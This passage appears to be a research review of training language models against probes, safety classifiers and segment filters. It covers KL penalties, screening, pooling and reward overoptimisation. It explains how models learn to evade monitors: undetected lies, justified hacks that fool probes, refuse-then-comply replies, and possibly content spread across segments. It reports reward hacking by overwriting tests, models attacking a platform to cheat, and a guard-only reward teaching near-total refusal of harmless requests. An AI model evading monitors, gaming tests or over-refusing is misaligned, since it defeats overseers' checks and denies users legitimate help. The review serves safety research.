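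New probes fitted after training could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly, which is reassuring because the training might have left nothing for them to find. The models didn't always behave as a developer would want, though. In the harmfulness experiments, they hardly ever refused openly, and many of their replies were disrupted text or treated a dangerous request as harmless.

### Why honesty took two penalties

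*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training reliably produced honest policies when the probe and KL penalties were both strong enough. At the mathematical optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β), which helps explain this result.

The table applies this formula to an invented example. The original model writes an honest solution 94.99% of the time, an open hack 5% of the time, and a hack with a justification that fools the probe 0.01% of the time. An honest solution earns 0.5 points on average because it sometimes fails, and either kind of hack earns 1 point. The probe penalty, when applied, subtracts 1 point from every open hack.

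| KL weight β | Probe penalty | Honest | Open hack | Justified hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strong) | 0 | 11.3% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 (strong) | 1 | 98.4% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 (weak) | 0 | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 (weak) | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The probe penalty removes the advantage of open hacks at either KL setting. With a weak KL penalty, the justified hack becomes dominant because its higher reward easily outweighs its rarity in the original model. With a strong KL penalty, the justified hack is too rare in the original model to overtake the honest solution. A strong KL penalty should also limit drift, although it restricts the model's output probabilities rather than its activations.

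Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had found the same pattern in a simpler setting. They gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful reply 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the average lie gets −0.1 points, far less than a truthful reply. Yet with a detector of about this accuracy and a weak KL penalty, the model learned during RL to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, and around 90% of its replies after training were undetected lies.

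The detector in that experiment always read the activations of the original model, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. As Cundy and Gleave strengthened the KL penalty, the share of lies fell towards zero. The KL penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

The amount of exploration mattered too. When the model learned from a fixed set of paired replies instead of sampling its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. This fits the idea that a model has to find an evasive reply by trial and error before training can reinforce it.

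A KL penalty holds the model close to the original, so it favours honesty only if the original is mostly honest, and if it is too strong the model learns little of the task. Cundy and Gleave doubt that their settings would be practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models have been using ever weaker KL penalties. According to Zhou and Tao, hacking and probe evasion were common in *The Obfuscation Atlas* at a KL weight of 0.0001. Likewise, in training against a segment filter, a KL penalty strong enough to discourage the model from spreading content across segments would also slow down whatever else the developers wanted to teach.

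### Accurate monitors, penalties and screening

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published a preliminary benchmark of interventions against hacking in their own coding environment, where a model can hack by overwriting the function that tests its solutions. The benchmark included the two main ways of using a monitor, which are penalizing flagged replies and dropping them from training (screening). When trained without either, Qwen3-4B went from almost no hacking to hacking in 79% of test answers.

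A perfectly accurate monitor worked well for both penalizing and screening out hacks. Hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and rose to only 0.9% with screening, and the models became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. The small rise occurred because screening removed successful hacks but left other attempts to overwrite the tests, which became more common.

Less accurate monitors still reduced hacking, but the models trained with them learned less about programming. Penalties generally prevented hacks better than screening did. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. But screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance at the same monitor accuracy, since a penalty can discourage good code that the monitor flagged by mistake.

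Screening can fail suddenly. In one run, an inaccurate monitor discarded more than half of the replies, so the few hacks it missed strongly influenced each update. The model was soon hacking in nearly all the remaining replies.

The most encouraging result came from using a probe as a penalty, which kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of the replies correctly during training. In the 2026 study, which had ten longer runs for each method, models learned to hack in most runs with a standard probe penalty. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, while the standard 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception and caught only 51% of the hacks in advance tests.

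In 2026, a probe trained on hacks from the environment again worked well, but developers can build such a probe only after seeing the hack. This would be a particular problem for detecting spreading, because developers can't collect natural examples of a strategy that no model has yet learned. They could write artificial examples, but a detector trained on those might miss the form a model learns through RL.

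*Countdown-Code* (2026), which used another programming task, also found that penalties could reduce hacking without harming legitimate performance. Removing hacks from the examples used before RL worked even better, keeping hacking near zero throughout. Both methods required a way to identify hacks correctly.

Fewer runs also learned to hack when Wong and colleagues used easier problems, on which honest attempts succeeded more often. Without a monitor, the share of runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%.

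Two of their other experiments used ordinary prose, which is closer to a chatbot's replies. In a medical task, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Screening with a more sensitive probe, combined with easier questions, lowered this behaviour by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The same approach largely failed on short biographies, where adding invented details increased the model's reward. The probe caught 68% of invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during RL. Using a stronger language model as a judge, set to flag more replies, stopped nearly all of this hacking.

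### Pooling under training pressure

When a probe scores every token, the way it combines those scores affects how well it withstands training. In *RL-Obfuscation*, a stress test that deliberately rewarded harmful output, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models trained with RL learned to evade detectors that used the mean or median of the token scores. Detectors that used the maximum or attention, a learned weighting of tokens, mostly kept working. In early experiments with ordinary rewards, Wong and colleagues similarly found that probes that averaged over the reply, or read only its last token, became easy to evade as replies grew longer, so the team switched to attention.

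This suggests that training can exploit averaging, which dilutes a few suspicious tokens among many harmless ones. Taking the maximum can still miss evidence that is faint at every token, but its success in the stress test suggests that RL could not easily make the evidence that faint while keeping the harmful content.

That difficulty may not carry over to segment filters, which Gupta and Jenner didn't test. If a model spreads content over several paragraphs, a probe might still give a high score at a token where the model draws on the earlier pieces. But a filter that scores each paragraph separately and takes the maximum could miss the content, because every paragraph could score low on its own.

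## Using a safety classifier as the reward

In safety training published in October 2025, the Qwen Team rewarded a small chat model when its replies were approved by a safety classifier of the kind services use to check replies. When this was the only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything.

### Two rewards for the same model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the training of Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The classifier was the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete text. It judged the reasoning and the final reply separately, labelling each as safe, controversial or unsafe. The first reward used only these verdicts:

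reward = 1 if the guard labels both parts safe, and 0 otherwise.

The second reward added a helpfulness score h from another model, WorldPM:

- min(−10, h) if the guard labels either part unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the reply is a refusal
- h in all other cases.

The reward is therefore at most −10 for an unsafe reply and at most −5 for a refusal. All the training requests were harmful, so this formula penalises refusals even where most people would consider them reasonable. The model scores highest when it says something safe and useful. In one published example, a user asked how to disguise an attack as an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model supplied a method, while the trained model gave advice on the characters' motives and the consequences of the crime.

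The team chose the training requests by having the original model write eight replies to each candidate and keeping only the requests that drew both safe and unsafe replies. The team then used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a reinforcement learning method that learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same request.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. Two other models judged safety. WildGuard is a safety classifier from other researchers, and Qwen3-235B is a much larger general model. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality.

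| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, combined | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, combined | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

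If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 requests, the guard-only model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones in direct mode. The combined reward avoided this and slightly improved chat quality, but accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2% in reasoning mode.

### Why refusing was enough

With the guard-only reward, a refusal earned the full point. A reply that hid forbidden content from the guard would have earned the same, so the reward did not favor hiding it. Refusals were also much easier to find by sampling. If the original model had refused every request at its average rate in direct mode, about two thirds of eight-reply samples would have included at least one refusal. This training did not meet the first of the four conditions for spreading, a continuing reward for the forbidden content.

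The combined reward may not have lacked it. WorldPM might give a detailed answer to a dangerous question a higher score than a safe alternative, and an unsafe reply that the guard missed would have kept that score. Suppose the detailed answer scores 2, the safe alternative scores 1, and the guard misses a share m of the detailed answers. The detailed answer then earns more on average only if

2m − 10(1 − m) > 1

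which means that m must exceed 11/12, or about 92%. Only a form of answer that the guard almost always misses would therefore pay.

### Judges with the same blind spot

The Qwen Team used other judges for the evaluation because the guard's own scores couldn't show whether the model had become safe or had learned to evade the guard.

After the model was trained with the combined reward, WildGuard rated 1.9% of its direct replies unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter standard, as it also flagged more replies than WildGuard before training. But some of the replies may contain harm that both WildGuard and the guard used in training missed. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

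Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, because the team used a related version of it to help label the guard's training data. If all three judges missed the same kind of forbidden content, that content would earn a good reward in training and count as safe in both evaluations. All three read complete replies, so splitting a plain statement between segments wouldn't hide it from them. They might still miss content written in an unfamiliar code, or split into pieces whose connection none of them recognised.

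*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that safety judges share many of their mistakes. Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a reply is harmful, confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies in a human-labelled test set. Another classifier, Llama Guard 3, confidently missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 if the two judges' errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

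The team then trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Jev's verdict on replies to harmful requests as the reward. They penalised refusals only on other requests. To track harm that Jev missed, they counted the replies that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe.

When the reward was the probability that a reply was harmless, missed harm decreased in all 11 runs. In the main run with a Llama model, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm. A developer who looked only at that share might wrongly conclude that the model was learning to evade the judge.

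Rounding the same probability to 0 or 1 reversed the result. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, although the model still did better than before on a standard safety benchmark. In 92% of the groups of eight replies to harmful requests, every reply got the same rounded reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The remaining groups had an unusually large influence on training.

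A different problem appeared when the team used WildGuard as the reward. In one of two runs, the share of replies that passed WildGuard but not a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. An opening refusal, like an opening justification, might mislead a segment filter less.

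These counts probably overstate the harm. In a sample from two Jev runs, people confirmed only 13.3% of the apparent misses as harmful. Lee and colleagues also gave stronger judges the ten replies that the classifier had confidently passed but whose final human label was harmful, and two frontier models caught only one. But the two human annotators disagreed about all ten, so the replies that both the classifier and the stronger judges miss may mostly be ones where harm is hard to define.

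### When the forbidden content still pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Suppose a violation adds g to the task reward, and the monitor catches it with probability q and subtracts λ. Breaking the rule then pays on average if

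g > q × λ

In the Qwen Team's guard-only training, g was zero, but it was large in the programming tasks where OpenAI's model concealed its cheating. Baum argues that when g is large, further training can make a model less safe, because it can make the model better at evading the monitor and so reduce q.

Some developers use a monitor this way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model-based judge examined code that had passed its tests, and the code received no reward if the judge classified it as a successful hack. The developers also tried to remove opportunities to cheat, for example by deleting project history that could reveal the solution. Such measures reduce g, so training relies less on the judge.

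Training a chatbot on user ratings could also reward forbidden content, because people who ask for it may rate a complete answer above a refusal. Those users could piece together content that the model had spread across segments, so this kind of training could meet two of the conditions for spreading.

A guard can improve safety without being part of the reward. The Qwen Team used the streaming version of its guard to check replies as they were generated. The system holds back 40 tokens and, if the guard flags them, makes the model go back and try again, up to five times. In direct mode, this raised the share of replies that Qwen3-235B judged safe from 47.5% to 85.7%, almost the same as training with the combined reward. In reasoning mode, it reached only 72.0%, compared with 83.4% for training. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens in direct mode and 101 in reasoning mode.

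### Earlier work on optimising a score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) studied what happens when developers reduce toxic language according to an automatic classifier's score. They filtered the training data, filtered the output and steered the model away from toxic text, but didn't use RL. They gave the model toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. When they combined all three methods, the chance that the classifier rated at least one continuation toxic fell from 87% to 8%.

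Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, but after the strongest interventions they disagreed with most of the classifier's remaining high scores. With the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier still rated toxic contained the word "gay". The model also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in African-American English. Optimising against a classifier can therefore teach a model to avoid harmless subjects, which is a less obvious form of the refusal problem.

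Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such optimisation can go before it does damage. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. As training increased the score from a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they simply selected the best of n replies, the gold score followed the formula

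gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the replies worse. With RL, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

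More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the useful KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of human or model comparisons. By that rule, doubling the useful divergence could require going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

Reward models still have odd preferences that training amplifies. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward model that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained later models on some of that output, which spread the behaviour.

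### Reward hacking in late 2026

Reward hacking remains unsolved. In a September overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero concludes that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they do so more often. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests. Making tests harder to exploit helps, but developers can't close every loophole.

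In more recent results, some models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks and found that recent Claude models no longer showed the hacking users had reported in earlier ones.

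Whether a model hacks still depends heavily on its opportunity to cheat. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked on a set of competition mathematics problems, while an automated check flagged most runs on another benchmark. Training a model to have a good character doesn't reliably prevent hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that models with such training still learned to hack when RL rewarded it.

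A hack can also spread between agents even after a monitor rejects it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Unlike a model in RL, though, those agents had a hack to copy.

### No direct test of spreading

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a generator against a segment filter or streaming guard and then tested whether the generator learned to spread forbidden content across segments. The Qwen Team and Lee and colleagues used judges that read whole replies, and neither tested for spreading.

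In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues used scores from their streaming monitor for safety training. They started with a Llama model that had lost its safety training and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The monitor scored each token in the rejected replies, and training reduced the probability of the highest-scoring tokens the most. The resulting model was more harmless than one trained on the same pairs without the scores, but its helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42 out of 10.

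This experiment gave spreading little chance to develop. The model learned from a fixed set of replies, so it never earned a reward for a new reply that got past the monitor. The monitor also read the request and all the earlier text. A direct test would need a generator that writes its own replies, a reward that still favors the forbidden content, and a filter that judges each segment separately. The experimenters could then check whether, as training proceeds, a larger share of replies pass in every segment but fail when read as a whole.
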